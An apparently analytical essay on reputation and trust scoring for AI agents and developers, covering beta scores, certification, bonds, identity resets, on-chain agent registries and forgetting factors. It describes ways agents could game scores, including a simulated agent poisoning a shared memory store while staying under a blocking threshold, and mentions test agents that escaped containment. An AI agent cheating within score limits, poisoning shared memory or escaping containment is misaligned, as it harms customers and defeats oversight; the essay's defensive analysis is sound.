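This approach assumes that the references are genuine and reasonably representative. Taylor and colleagues point out that agents will probably choose referees who liked them, so the references will be too favourable overall even if nobody can alter them. Suppose an agent has satisfied 12 of its 20 customers and presents references from ten of the satisfied ones. A buyer who treats these as a random sample gives the agent a score of 11/12, or 0.92. Counting all 20 customers gives 13/22, or 0.59. Buyers should therefore ask how many jobs the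 agent has done and, if possible, choose the referees themselves. References don't help an agent doing its first job anywhere, and they disadvantage agents whose past customers insist on confidentiality.

Certification replaces customers' opinions with an expert's. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI is another "market for lemons", where careful companies can't charge more because buyers can't identify them. It cites a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners, in which 73% thought that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

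A certificate should raise a newcomer's score less the more often unsound products get one. Suppose half of new products are sound and the certifier passes 90% of those. If it also passes 20% of the unsound ones, a certified product has an 82% chance of being sound. If it passes 60% of them, the chance falls to 60%. The certifier therefore needs its own track record, based on how the products it approves turn out.

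Papakonstantinou and colleagues support their proposal by comparing it to certification in healthcare, sustainability and security, which is a reason to try it but doesn't show that it would work for AI. They criticise current AI tests for being run on models instead of deployed systems, and only once, before release. They would base certificates on verified outcomes in use, which would make the certificates more informative but delay them, since a new product has no such outcomes at launch. Certification is also likely to favour large companies, because a $50,000 assessment costs 5 cents per customer for a company with a million customers and $50 per customer for one with a thousand.

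A newcomer can post a bond, a deposit that it forfeits if it fails. The money should preferably go to the customer it harmed. If a failure would cost the customer $1,000 and the bond is $1,000, the customer has little need to know how reliable the newcomer is.

Willingness to post the bond is also evidence of reliability. An agent that fails 1% of the time loses an average of $10 per job, while one that fails 30% of the time loses an average of $300. If the job pays $100, only the reliable agent has a reason to accept.

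This argument assumes that someone impartial can establish whether a failure occurred and that the bond is large enough, but no start-up could post a bond to cover a catastrophe. Bonds also exclude capable newcomers that have little capital. A customer who can collect the bond has a reason to allege failures that didn't happen. The argument is only about incentives, so it isn't evidence that bonds work in agent markets.

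*AgentValve* (2026), a proposed payment system for such markets, instead charges new providers a nonrefundable entry fee, in return for which they can receive limited initial trust. The fee makes it expensive to register agents in bulk. But good and bad providers pay the same amount, so paying the fee is weaker evidence of quality than posting a bond would be.

### When a known developer releases a new model

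A new model from an established developer has no outcomes of its own, but its predecessor may have thousands. Giving the new model that full record assumes that nothing important has changed, but ignoring the record discards evidence that is probably relevant.

A compromise is to carry over a fraction δ of the old evidence and add it to the uniform prior. If the old model had r good and s bad outcomes, the new one starts from Beta(1 + δr, 1 + δs). For 190 good and 10 bad outcomes with δ = 0.1, this gives Beta(20, 2) and a score of 20/22, or 0.909, compared with 0.946 for the old model. δ applies only once, at release, unlike the forgetting factor λ.

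If δ is too high, a bad new model can keep a high score for too long because of its predecessor's reputation. Suppose the new model succeeds only 70% of the time, and buyers stop using a model when its score falls below 0.8. If failures arrive at exactly the expected rate, the score takes about 294 outcomes, including roughly 88 failures, to fall to 0.8 with δ = 1. With δ = 0.1, it takes about 24 outcomes, including seven failures.

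A high δ also makes it hard to recover from a bad record. If the old model had 20 good and 80 bad outcomes, and the developer has fixed the fault so that the new one succeeds 95% of the time, the score takes about 404 new outcomes to reach 0.8 with δ = 1, and about 44 with δ = 0.1.

If δ is too low, a good new model falls into the newcomer trap. At δ = 0, its score starts at 0.5, so buyers who require at least 0.9 never try it. A low δ also lets a developer wipe out a bad record by releasing a new version. For the record of 20 good and 80 bad outcomes, a new release would raise the score from 0.21 to 0.5 at δ = 0, but only to 0.25 at δ = 0.1.

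### Choosing how much to carry over

The right δ depends on how much reliability tends to change between versions. A scorer can treat a release as one step in Liu's general trust model, which lets reliability change between observations. Suppose success rates typically move up or down by a standard deviation τ from one version to the next. The uncertainty about the new model is then the uncertainty left by the old record plus the uncertainty from the change:

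v = m(1 − m)/(r + s + 3) + τ²

Here m is the old model's score. The formula for the weight of a group prior converts v into a number of outcomes. For the record of 190 good and 10 bad, a τ of 5 percentage points gives a δ of about 0.08, and a τ of 1 percentage point gives a δ of about 0.7.

The calculation also shows that δ shouldn't be the same for every record. If the old model had 19,000 good and 1,000 bad outcomes, a δ of 0.1 would carry over 2,000 of them. The scorer would then claim to know the new model's success rate to within about half a percentage point before anyone had used it. But with a τ of 5 points, a record is worth only about 16 outcomes to the new model, however long it is. Capping the number of outcomes carried over is therefore safer than carrying over a fixed fraction.

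A scorer can estimate τ by comparing earlier models with their successors, and HABIT offers a way to do this. Teacy and colleagues suggest treating outcomes from another context as if a different observer had reported them, and learning from many parties how well one context predicts the other. Their contexts were different types of service, such as text and image search, but an old and a new version of a model could also serve as the two contexts. This is difficult with few releases. One version of HABIT needed data on at least five web servers before it could improve on its starting guess, and many developers have released fewer than five comparable models.

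A scorer without enough past releases has to judge from what has changed. Taylor and colleagues describe a simple measure of similarity between contexts, the number of traits they share divided by the number of distinct traits in both. Suppose the scorer describes each version by its training, tools, safeguards and use. If only the safeguards differ, the versions share three traits out of five, which would give a δ of 0.6. But the result would be the same whether the developer had strengthened the safeguards or removed them. Somebody has to assess what each change does to each safety claim:

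- **Training.** A small correction to an existing model probably leaves most of its behaviour alone, which supports a high δ. A model trained from scratch may share little with its predecessor except the name.
- **Tools.** If only the new version can send payments, δ should be 0 for claims about unauthorised payments, even if it is high for claims about refusing harmful requests.
- **Safeguards.** A filter that stays the same can keep much of its own record when the model behind it changes. The new model may still phrase harmful answers in ways the filter misses.
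- **Use.** The same model can behave differently when people use it differently. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) gave seven models varying numbers of ordinary tasks before exposing them to a threat. They were least safe when the threat came at the very start of the conversation. A record from long working sessions could therefore overstate a model's safety in a product whose users ask one question and leave.

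Developers also sometimes update a model without changing its name. If the scorer doesn't find out, the whole old record carries over, just as it would with δ = 1. A scoring system needs developers to report such changes, or it has to rerun a fixed set of tests regularly to detect them.

### Keeping the developer's record separate

Whether a developer publishes test results on time, reports incidents promptly or keeps its test agents contained depends more on its staff and procedures than on any model. These outcomes belong in the developer's record, and releasing a new model shouldn't reduce their weight. For instance, OpenAI's failure to contain the agents that broke into Hugging Face should still count in full against the company's containment claims after its next release.

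Pooling the outcomes of all a developer's models would hide the bad models. Suppose a developer has released ten models. Nine have 990 good and 10 bad outcomes each, and the tenth, which the developer withdrew early, has 50 of each. The pooled score is 0.985. This is far too optimistic for someone deciding whether to try the developer's eleventh model, because the tenth model was one of only ten releases but contributed about 1% of the outcomes.

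Counting releases is better. With a uniform prior, nine good releases out of ten give the next one a 10/12 chance of being good. If a good model succeeds 99% of the time and a bad one 50%, the new model's starting score is about 0.91, almost the same as the 0.909 from Beta(20, 2). After one failure, however, the Beta(20, 2) score falls to 0.87, while the score based on releases falls to 0.54, because a failure is 50 times as likely from a bad model as from a good one. After ten successes and no failures, the score based on releases is 0.99.

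Sorting models into two types is crude, and a full hierarchical model would allow for everything in between. With either approach, the scorer should use each old outcome only once. If the earlier models' outcomes have already shaped the new model's prior through the developer's record, carrying over a fraction δ of them would count the same evidence twice.

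## Escaping a bad record by changing identity

A party can raise its score by dropping its record and starting over exactly when its success rate is below a newcomer's starting score. This is because its score is a weighted average of the starting score, a/(a + b), and its own success rate, r/(r + s).

### When restarting pays

If buyers follow the mean score and a new identity is free, a party gains by restarting when:

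(r + a)/(r + s + a + b) < a/(a + b)

The inequality simplifies to r/s < a/b. Under Beta(1, 1), restarting raises an agent's score once bad outcomes outnumber good ones. Under Beta(2, 1), which gives newcomers a higher score, it does so once more than a third of outcomes are bad. An agent with 60 good and 40 bad outcomes scores 0.60 under either prior. It would keep its name under Beta(1, 1), where a newcomer scores 0.50, but would do better to restart under Beta(2, 1), where a newcomer scores 0.67.

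Now suppose a new identity costs c, and the party's income rises in proportion to its score. If V is the extra income from raising the score from 0 to 1, restarting pays when:

V × (as − br)/((a + b)(r + s + a + b)) > c

The table takes V as $100 and applies the formula to an agent with 20 good and 80 bad outcomes.

| Prior | Starting score | Free restart pays if bad outcomes exceed | Break-even cost for this agent | Cost that deters every party |
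|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 9) | 0.10 | 90% | None needed | $10 |
| Beta(1, 1) | 0.50 | 50% | $29 | $50 |
| Beta(2, 1) | 0.67 | 33% | $45 | $67 |

A market that raises the starting score makes restarting profitable for more offenders, unless it also charges more for new identities. Buyers can remove much of the temptation to restart by using a lower credible bound instead of the mean. Under a Beta(1, 1) prior, the 95% lower bound is 0.05 for a newcomer and about 0.14 for this agent, so restarting would lower its score. However, this method also gives newcomers even less trust.

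Offenders who return under new identities also lower the starting scores of honest newcomers. Suppose 100 honest agents with a 90% success rate join a market in the same month as 300 returning offenders with a 20% success rate. New accounts then succeed 37.5% of the time on average, and a scorer who learned the prior from their results would start the honest agents at about 0.38.

The restart condition compares scores on the day of the switch, but a party that has fixed its faults may want to switch while its old score is still above a newcomer's. If the agent with 60 good and 40 bad outcomes now succeeds every time, a single job under a new name gives it a higher Beta(1, 1) score than its old record does. The new score may be more accurate, but buyers can't tell this agent from an offender that hasn't changed. A forgetting factor lets such an agent recover under its old name.

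### Why newcomers have to pay their dues

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, worked out how much cooperation can survive when anyone can change names for free. In their repeated game, players from a large population are paired at random each period, and each player either cooperates or defects. If both cooperate, each gets 1. If both defect, each gets 0. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other player loses 1. A fraction α of players then leaves, and the same number of new players arrives.

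Players can see what each name has done, but they can't tell a new player from an old one with a new name. Friedman and Resnick measure success by the average payoff per player per period, which is 1 if everyone always cooperates.

If names are permanent, full cooperation is easy to sustain. Players cooperate with newcomers and with anyone who behaved properly last time, and they defect for one period against anyone who didn't. A player who cheats gains 1 now and loses 2 in the next period, so cheating is a net loss for anyone likely enough to still be playing.

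Free name changes ruin this arrangement because a cheat can return as a newcomer, and everyone will cooperate with it. In theory, players could prevent cheating by agreeing to all defect forever after a single defection, but then one malicious player or one mistaken keypress would end all cooperation. Limiting the punishment to a set period fails too, because in a large population somebody makes a mistake in almost every period.

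Friedman and Resnick's solution is for newcomers to "pay their dues". When an established player meets a newcomer, the newcomer cooperates and the established player sometimes defects. Starting again then means paying dues again. A public random signal determines when dues apply, so that newcomers pay no more than deterrence requires. In a large population with hardly any mistakes, the required probability is:

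q = 1/((1 − α)(2 − α))

If α is 0.1, players stay for ten periods on average and q is about 0.58. A player that cheats gains 1 immediately and has a 90% chance of still playing next period. If dues apply then, it loses 2 if it meets an established player, or 1 if it meets a newcomer that it could otherwise have exploited. The average loss is 1.9, so the expected loss is 0.9 × 0.58 × 1.9, which is almost exactly 1 and cancels the gain from cheating.

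Honest newcomers also bear the dues. In this example, a newcomer expects to lose about 1.05 in its first period compared with full cooperation, and later recovers about half of that by collecting dues from others. The overall loss is α/(2 − α) per player per period, or about 5% of the value of full cooperation.

Other conventions can do slightly better, but Friedman and Resnick prove that none can do substantially better in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes. Any convention has to leave newcomers worse off than established players, or somebody would cheat and return under a new identity. The least wasteful way to create that gap is to transfer value from newcomers to established players. Charging dues only after someone has misbehaved would spare newcomers during periods without misbehavior, but a large population has almost no such periods.

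Dues take various forms outside the model. Friedman and Resnick mention eBay sellers who waited for a new buyer's cheque to clear before posting the goods, and online card traders who made the newcomer send its card first. Their result also implies that starting newcomers on low-stakes work is a wasteful deterrent, because the newcomer loses out and no one else gains. This objection to trial tasks isn't decisive, because the model assumes that all players are equally capable and that reputation only motivates them, whereas a trial task also shows a buyer how good a newcomer is.

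The model assumes that the public history is accurate and that players leave for outside reasons instead of choosing the moment to cheat and go. Matters would be worse if either assumption were false. The loss also depends on how long players stay. It falls to 0.5% per period at an α of 0.01, so dues do less harm in a market with stable participants than in one where most agents do a few jobs and disappear.

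### Fees and names that can't be replaced

Friedman and Resnick consider two ways to avoid mistreating newcomers. One is to charge an entry fee for every new name. If the market shares the fees equally among players, an honest player who stays for an average time gets its money back, while a cheat pays again with each new name. But players who expect to leave early don't recover the fee, and others may stay on just to collect their share. If the market keeps the money, the fee shuts out players who have little to gain from joining.

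In their example, money matters a hundredth as much to wealthy players as it does to poor ones. With α at 0.1, the fee would have to be about 111 to stop a wealthy player from cheating for a gain of 1. A poor player can't earn more than about 10 over its whole time in the game, so it would never pay 111. A fee of 10 or less would let poor players in but cost a wealthy cheat the equivalent of at most 0.1.

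This problem is acute in agent markets. At the one-cent median payment that Ramji and colleagues found, a $30 fee equals 3,000 typical sales, more than twice the number an average provider made in their five-month sample. An operator planning to steal $1,000 would hardly notice the fee. One advantage of fees over bonds is that nobody has to judge whether a party misbehaved.

The other remedy is what Friedman and Resnick call a once-in-a-lifetime identifier. An issuer gives each person one permanent pseudonym for each market or community, and other participants distrust anyone who doesn't use one. A cryptographic method called a blind signature keeps the issuer from learning which pseudonym belongs to whom. Friedman and Resnick compare it to an envelope lined with carbon paper:

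1. The applicant writes a new pseudonym on a letter, seals it in the envelope and signs the outside with her real name.
2. The issuer checks that she hasn't already had a pseudonym for this market, then signs the envelope without opening it.
3. The carbon paper copies the issuer's signature onto the letter. She takes the letter out and shows it to other participants as proof that the pseudonym is valid.

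Honest entrants avoid both dues and fees, but they have to prove their real identity to the issuer, which excludes anyone who can't. They should also wait a random time before using the pseudonym, or the issuer could link it to the most recent applicant. An honest entrant who makes a serious mistake can't start again, but the punishment doesn't have to be permanent. In Friedman and Resnick's solution for permanent names, it lasts one period.

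The scheme also depends on people refusing to lend their real identities to others. One person may have good reasons to run a hundred AI agents, so for agents the permanent pseudonym would have to belong to the owner, and every agent would have to display it.

### Buying a good record

The ERC-8004 standard has neither remedy. The specification published by Ethereum lets anyone register an agent by calling a public function, and it doesn't require owners to disclose any earlier agent. Ledger, which makes cryptocurrency wallets, is therefore wrong to claim that under the standard malicious agents "cannot simply reset their identity to escape a poor reputation".

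An owner can also acquire a good record without earning it, by taking over an agent that already has one. The specification makes each agent a transferable token and attaches ratings to the token's number, so the ratings pass to the new owner. Its first draft, *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), listed transferable tokens only as a possible future direction, though it already let an agent change its controlling address. *ERC-8122* (Makeig, 2025), another draft registry standard, also provides for ownership transfer.

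Suppose an agent's record is good enough for customers to trust it with a $1,000 order. Someone who plans to steal the money would pay up to $1,000 for the agent's identity, and an honest owner who expects to earn only another $200 from it has a reason to sell. An owner who is closing down has an even stronger reason.

One argument for allowing such sales comes from a model by the economist Steven Tadelis, which Friedman and Resnick cite. In the model, the chance to sell a name on retirement gives its owner a reason to behave well until the end. An owner who leaves without selling loses nothing by cheating its last customers. But the argument depends on the name keeping its value after the sale, which requires customers to trust a new owner they know nothing about.

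The registries record transfers publicly, so a scorer could drop the old record at a transfer if it is better than a newcomer's starting score and keep it if it is worse. Neither buying a token with a good record nor moving one with a bad record to another wallet would then raise the score. This is better than erasing the record at every transfer, which would let an offender escape its bad outcomes by sending the token to a second wallet of its own. An honest buyer who keeps the same software and staff would lose a useful record, so it should be able to request an exception with evidence that they are unchanged.

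Transfers are often innocent. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* found that an account associated with one platform, Nookplot, had registered 6,975 agents and transferred 6,909 of them to separate addresses, apparently to distribute identities to users. The rule would not harm these users if the transfer came before the first rating. It would miss any sale made by handing over the wallet's private key, because the registered owner stays the same.

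### Making penalties follow the owner

An offender can also leave a bad record behind by moving to another registry. ERC-8004 has a separate registry on each blockchain, and an agent's owner decides whether to declare its identities on other blockchains. Of the 173,473 agents in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, only 629 declared identities on two or more of the main networks. Among 159 agents rated on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, scores on the two networks were practically uncorrelated.

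*Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposal posted on an Ethereum research forum, would give each agent one non-transferable identity. The owner links the agent's registrations on different networks to this identity by signing with the same key. TAP combines the ratings from those registrations into a score from 0 to 10,000. Authorised parties can deduct points for misconduct, and the deduction stays even if the owner later unlinks the network where the misconduct happened.

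Under TAP's formula, however, an owner can still gain by restarting. An agent with 1,024 perfect ratings on one network scores 7,500, and a deduction of 5,000 brings it down to 2,500. If the owner registers a new identity with another key, a single perfect rating gives it a score of 4,000. For this agent, restarting is worthwhile after any deduction above 3,500, and the owner gains more from it as the penalty gets more severe. The owner can also keep bad ratings out of the score by never linking the network they come from, because TAP rejects ratings from unlinked networks.

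The proposal acknowledges that non-transferable identities rule out resale. It suggests letting owners name delegated operators instead, but an owner could then rent out a good record that it can't sell. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* also warns against combining scores before each registry is reliable on its own, since manipulation on the weakest network would then spread to the others.

A penalty lasts only if the party it falls on can't easily replace its identity. Under the Regulated Agent Mandate Standard, a draft announced in the forum discussion of *ERC-8004*, a verified person or organisation grants an agent authority for a limited purpose, time and amount of money. The limit reduces what the agent can steal at once, so a smaller entry cost is enough to deter cheating. But the draft is about permission to move regulated assets, and a scorer would still have to add each agent's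 outcomes to the record of the person or organisation that authorised it.

If verification accepts any registered company, an offender can set up a new company for each agent. Verifiers therefore have to identify the people who control each company and recognise them when they return with a new one.

Even finding the right owner can be difficult. On Base, one contract belonging to the platform UniAgent holds 1,243 agent identities. Penalising the registered owner for one bad agent would also penalise the other 1,242, while penalising only the agent would let its operator return through the same platform. A platform should therefore give each operator a stable identifier and report it to the scorer. If the platform refuses, the scorer can hold it responsible for its agents, which gives it a reason to screen operators.

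No one can currently require registries to honour each other's penalties. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes the open internet as having no central authority governing agents, and lists identity standards among the missing infrastructure.

### What binding does to privacy

A permanent pseudonym can hold someone to account within one market without revealing their name. *Anonymity, Pseudonymity, and Deliberation* (Moore, 2018) distinguishes how hard an identity is to replace from how far it connects a person's activities in different places. A penalty can follow someone across markets only if their identity connects their activities in those markets, and this connection causes most of the loss of privacy.

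The loss of privacy is greatest with legal names. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Anonymity, Identity, and Lies* describes real names online as an index to huge, permanent collections of information about people. If an agent pays on a public blockchain, publishing its owner's name could expose what the owner buys, from whom and how often. That might reveal a business's suppliers or an individual's medical problem.

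Friedman and Resnick's answer is to choose how broad each arena is. One pseudonym for all online auctions gives buyers more history to judge by than one for a single category of goods, but it links sales the seller may want to keep separate. They give the example of someone who sells both sex toys and children's toys.

A sensible rule for agents might give each owner one pseudonym per broad type of service and link those pseudonyms only for grave misconduct such as theft. Blind signatures would hinder this linking. If even the issuer can't tell who holds a pseudonym, a defrauded customer can't find the owner to sue, and a second market can't find out that the first expelled the same person. An issuer could solve this by keeping a secret record of who holds each pseudonym and disclosing an owner's identity only after a fair hearing, but someone could steal or misuse that record.

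### When a developer's record should follow

A large AI developer can't disappear the way the owner of an anonymous wallet can, but it can retire a model name, release through a subsidiary or become part of another company. It can also benefit from using two names without abandoning either. Suppose a developer makes 50 safe releases and ten risky ones, and five of the risky ones fail. Under one name, it has 55 good outcomes and five bad ones, and scores 0.90. If it puts the risky releases under a subsidiary's name, the main brand scores 0.98 and the subsidiary scores 0.50, the same as a newcomer.

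eBay had a partial answer for its own users. Friedman and Resnick note that a member could change names through an official procedure, and that the feedback followed. The rule worked only for members who declared the change, since anyone could still register again. Scorers of AI developers are better placed, because they can consult company filings, product documentation and the press.

The rules in this table are proposals. They treat outcomes about a model separately from outcomes about its developer.

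| Change | Outcomes about the model | Outcomes about the developer |
|---|---|---|
| The same model gets a new name | All follow | All follow |
| The developer replaces the model | A fraction follows, depending on what changed | All follow |
| A subsidiary releases the model | Same as for a release by the parent | The parent's record follows if the parent controls safety decisions |
| One company buys another | Stay with each model | Stay separate until the companies share staff and procedures |
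| A company splits in two | Stay with each model | Both successors receive the full record |
| An outside firm modifies an open-weight model | A fraction follows | None follow |

Outcomes recorded for a model should carry over to a new name if the system is substantially the same. A scorer can ask the developer what has changed and compare test results under the old and new names. Similar results don't prove that the models are identical, so a developer that claims to have replaced a model should have to document the change.

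For outcomes about a developer, the main test is control. The scorer needs to know who can delay a release, who runs the safety tests and who handles incidents. If the parent company does all this, the subsidiary should not have a separate record. If the subsidiary has its own staff and can refuse the parent's instructions, it should have its own record, although the parent's record may still help set its prior.

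Mergers need more care because pooling two records can produce a score that describes neither company. Suppose a developer with 90 good and ten bad outcomes, scored at 0.89, buys one with 20 good and 80 bad, scored at 0.21. Pooling their outcomes gives 0.55. While the two still work separately, separate scores serve customers better. Once the buyer's staff and procedures take over, the acquired company's failures are less predictive of future conduct and can carry less weight. They should still appear in the published history so that a developer can't hide its bad record by selling itself.

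A company that splits in two could assign its successes to one successor and its failures to the other, then close the one with the failures. Copying the full record to both prevents this, but it may be unfair to a successor that had no part in the failures. That successor should be able to show that different people and procedures were responsible. Employees who leave to found a new company shouldn't automatically inherit their old employer's record, especially since some may have left because they objected to its conduct.

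A further test is whether the new organisation uses the old one's reputation. If a subsidiary advertises its parent's safety record to win customers, the parent's failures should count against the subsidiary too.

None of these tests depends on motive, which outsiders can rarely prove. Companies rename products for ordinary reasons, such as settling a trademark dispute or simplifying a product line, and a rename soon after a scandal may be a coincidence. The old record should carry over to the new name whatever the reason. Motive matters only when the scorer decides whether to add a penalty, and the best practical evidence of motive is whether the developer disclosed the change. A developer that announces the change in advance and links the new name to the old record has done nothing wrong. If a developer hides the connection and the scorer discovers it, the scorer should restore the old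 record and count the concealment as a separate bad outcome for the developer's honesty. Otherwise, a developer caught hiding a rename would be no worse off than if it had disclosed it.

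## How rated parties respond to their scores

A party can profit from cheating without changing its name. It can cheat while its score is still high, using up a good record that it earned honestly. Whether it does so depends on how much it can gain and how much it would lose from a lower score. If it would lose enough, scoring may make it behave better than it otherwise would.

### Spending a good record

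Suppose an agent delivers 100 good outcomes and then ten bad ones. If old outcomes count as much as new ones, its score is 101/112, or 0.90. A buyer who requires a score of at least 0.8 would keep hiring the agent until its 25th bad outcome.

With a forgetting factor of 0.9, the score falls much faster, because a long clean record counts as only ten good outcomes. Ten failures reduce those to about 3.5 and add about 6.5 bad outcomes, so the score drops to 4.5/12, or about 0.37. The same buyer would leave after the second failure. But the score also recovers quickly, returning to 0.8 after 15 good outcomes.

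The table compares four forgetting factors for an agent that starts with 100 good outcomes. In the last column, the agent then fails 100 times in a row before it reforms.

| λ | Score after 100 good outcomes | Score after ten failures | Failures that bring it below 0.8 | Good outcomes to regain 0.8 after 100 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 25 | 303 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 14 | 122 |
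| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 4 | 35 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.37 | 2 | 19 |

A score that detects new faults quickly therefore also forgets old ones quickly. This is fair to an agent whose owner has fixed a fault, but it also helps a swindler who can wait. A scorer can publish two scores, one with a λ of about 0.9 to show a recent collapse and one with no forgetting to keep an old fraud visible.

Neither score distinguishes an agent that cheats sparingly from an honest agent with the same error rate, because their records would look the same. Without forgetting, an agent can cheat on nearly one job in five indefinitely and stay above 0.8. With λ at 0.9, it can cheat on one job in 12.

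### What one cheat costs

A party that cheats once earns less on later jobs because its score is lower. Suppose the pay for each job rises linearly with the score and is $10 higher at a score of 1 than at 0. The loss then depends on λ and on the party's patience. In this table, an impatient party values income from the next job at 95% of income today, and a patient one values it at 99.9%. Both have long clean records.

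| λ | Cost of one cheat to an impatient party | Cost to a patient party |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | $5.46 | $8.25 |
| 0.99 | $1.57 | $8.91 |
| 1, after 1,000 good outcomes | $0.19 | $5.95 |

A short memory deters the impatient party best, because most of the loss comes soon. The patient party has slightly more to lose when λ is 0.99. Without forgetting, one failure makes less difference as a party's record grows, so the parties that customers trust most have the least to lose from cheating once.

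*Optimal Windows for Aggregating Ratings in Electronic Marketplaces* examines sites that show a seller's average rating over a fixed number of past sales. It suggests ways to choose that number so that honesty is the seller's best policy under the widest range of conditions.

There is no agreed way to choose λ. In *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models*, ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone cite a suggestion to set it at 1 − 1/m, where m is roughly the number of outcomes over which a party's behaviour stays the same. If behaviour is stable for about 100 jobs, λ would be 0.99. They note that the suggestion comes with no method for estimating m.

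A single λ can also be wrong in both directions for the same party. ElSalamouny and colleagues describe a party that switches between two hidden states. In the good state it succeeds 95% of the time and has a 1% chance of switching after each job. In the bad state it succeeds 5% of the time and has a 25% chance of switching back. The table compares the beta score with the best possible forecast, which requires knowing all these probabilities.

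| Latest outcomes | Best forecast of success | Score with λ = 0.9 | Score with λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long clean run | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Then one failure | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Then a second failure | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.38 |
| Then a third failure | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Then one success | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.53 |

Under the best forecast, one failure is probably bad luck, but two in a row probably mean the party's state has changed. With λ at 0.9, the score is about right after one failure and far too high after three. With λ at 0.5, it falls too far after the first failure and then recovers too slowly. A scorer that expects sudden switches would do better to model them directly. Even in that model, switches are random, whereas a strategic party chooses when to switch.

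### Heavier penalties for failure

A scoring system can also penalize cheating more heavily by counting each failure more than once. If every failure counts as ten, an agent with 100 good outcomes falls below a score of 0.8 after three failures instead of 25, even if old outcomes keep their full weight.

Counting each error ten times also lowers the scores of honest parties that sometimes err. In the long run, a party with an error rate of e scores (1 − e)/(1 − e + 10e). An agent that errs on 1% of jobs scores 0.91, and one that errs on 5% scores 0.66. A buyer who keeps a cut-off of 0.8, which previously allowed errors on one job in five, would exclude every agent that errs on more than about 2.4% of jobs. Buyers therefore need a new cut-off, because the score no longer estimates the chance of success.

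Combining heavy penalties with a short memory makes scores erratic. Suppose a failure counts ten times as much as a success, and each new outcome cuts the weight of earlier ones by 10% (λ = 0.9). A single failure then lowers a spotless agent's score from 0.92 to 0.48, and the agent needs 17 good outcomes in a row to get back to 0.8. An honest agent that errs at random on one job in 20 would score below 0.8 at least 58% of the time. Many such agents would lose their customers for long periods, and some would do better by taking a new name or preventing their mistakes from being recorded.

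Heavy penalties make more sense for failures that honest parties almost never cause, such as taking payment and delivering nothing. A scorer that can't distinguish these failures from ordinary mistakes has to choose between tolerating some fraud and driving out some honest parties.

### A simulated agent that turned bad

In *SuperLocalMemory*, Bhardwaj (2026) tested a beta trust score on an agent that misbehaves after building up trust. The system is a memory store that several AI agents share, and a malicious agent can poison it by writing false information for the others to read. Each of ten simulated agents started from Beta(2, 1), a score of 0.67, and carried out 200 operations. In one scenario, an agent behaved normally for 100 operations and then wrote contradictory content. Its score fell from 0.902 to 0.249, below the 0.3 threshold at which the system blocks an agent from writing.

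The system must have weighted bad operations more heavily than good ones or discounted some of the early record. With equal weights and no discounting, 100 good and 100 bad operations would have left the score at 102/203, or 0.50. Bhardwaj says that negative signals carry more weight but doesn't report the weights behind these scores. The paper's written update rule starts every agent at 1.0, which doesn't match the test.

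A rough reconstruction from the reported scores, assuming old evidence is not discounted, gives about 7 units of evidence from the good operations and about 27 from the bad ones. If every bad operation counted equally, the score would have dropped below the 0.3 threshold only at about the 77th bad operation. By then, the agent could have filled the shared memory with false entries. Under the same weights, an agent that knew the threshold could make more than a third of its writes false and never be blocked.

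The test therefore shows that a party with a good record can eventually get a bad beta score, which the arithmetic already implied. It is one small simulation with synthetic data, run by the system's only developer. In practice, the hard part is recognising a false entry when an agent writes it. The simulation made this easy because the attacker's entries openly contradicted earlier ones.

### Many small deals and one large fraud

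The agents in these examples gained about the same amount each time they cheated, but a real swindler picks the most valuable job. In value imbalance, a seller builds a record on small honest deals and then cheats on a large one. Jøsang and Ismail describe an example in which a fake painting nearly sold for $135,805. A seller with 200 honest sales at $10 each would have a score of 0.995 before such a fraud and still have 0.99 afterwards.

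Weighting reports by the value of the sale, as Jøsang and Ismail suggest, only delays the problem if small sales have a fixed low weight. At a weight of 0.1, 50 perfect sales still bring the score to 0.86, and 500 bring it to 0.98.

Weighting each past sale by its value relative to the current purchase works better. The 200 small sales totaled $2,000, about 1.5% of the painting's price, so they would count as 0.015 of one good outcome. The seller's score for this purchase would then be 0.504, barely above a stranger's. To reach 0.9, the seller would need honest sales worth eight times the painting's price.

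Having to build a record of honest sales is a serious obstacle for most swindlers, but those sales usually make a profit, so the record takes more time than money to build. Accomplices can also fake large sales by trading with each other.

Weighting by value also lets an agent fail small customers with little effect on its score. Suppose each dollar of work counts as one outcome, and an agent has done $10,000 of good work on large orders. It could botch 10,000 one-cent lookups and still score 0.99. Separate scores for different price ranges would prevent this, much as Qiao's separate records for easy and hard tasks keep good results on one from hiding failures on the other.

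The most direct protection is to limit how much a party can take in one job. In the earlier example, cheating once never cost the party more than $8.91 in lost income, so concern for its score alone would not deter it from stealing $1,000. A buyer can limit the possible loss by splitting a large order into smaller ones or holding back payment until delivery.

AI developers can create a similar imbalance by keeping dozens of minor commitments and breaking an important one, which is another reason to count serious breaches separately.

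### Whether scores make developers safer

Publicity has sometimes changed how AI companies behave. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples. Google adjusted its AI search summaries after people shared one that recommended putting glue on pizza. OpenAI removed contract clauses that barred departing employees from disparaging the company after the news site Vox reported them. These examples don't show how often publicity works, or whether it leads developers to invest in safety before anything goes wrong.

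The researchers studied that question with evolutionary game theory, which models players who follow simple strategies and copy the ones that earn more, so those strategies spread. Developers make either safe or unsafe products. Users can always adopt a product, never adopt it, or follow one of two kinds of media. Careful media charge for their reports and are usually right, while careless media are free and no more accurate than chance.

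The table gives the payoffs in one of the paper's settings, where careful reports are 90% accurate and cost 0.05. The first number in each cell is the user's payoff and the second is the developer's.

| User's strategy | Safe product | Unsafe product |
|---|---|---|
| Always adopt | 0.40, 0.20 | −0.80, 0.40 |
| Follow careful media | 0.31, 0.16 | −0.13, 0.04 |
| Follow careless media | 0.20, 0 | −0.40, 0.20 |
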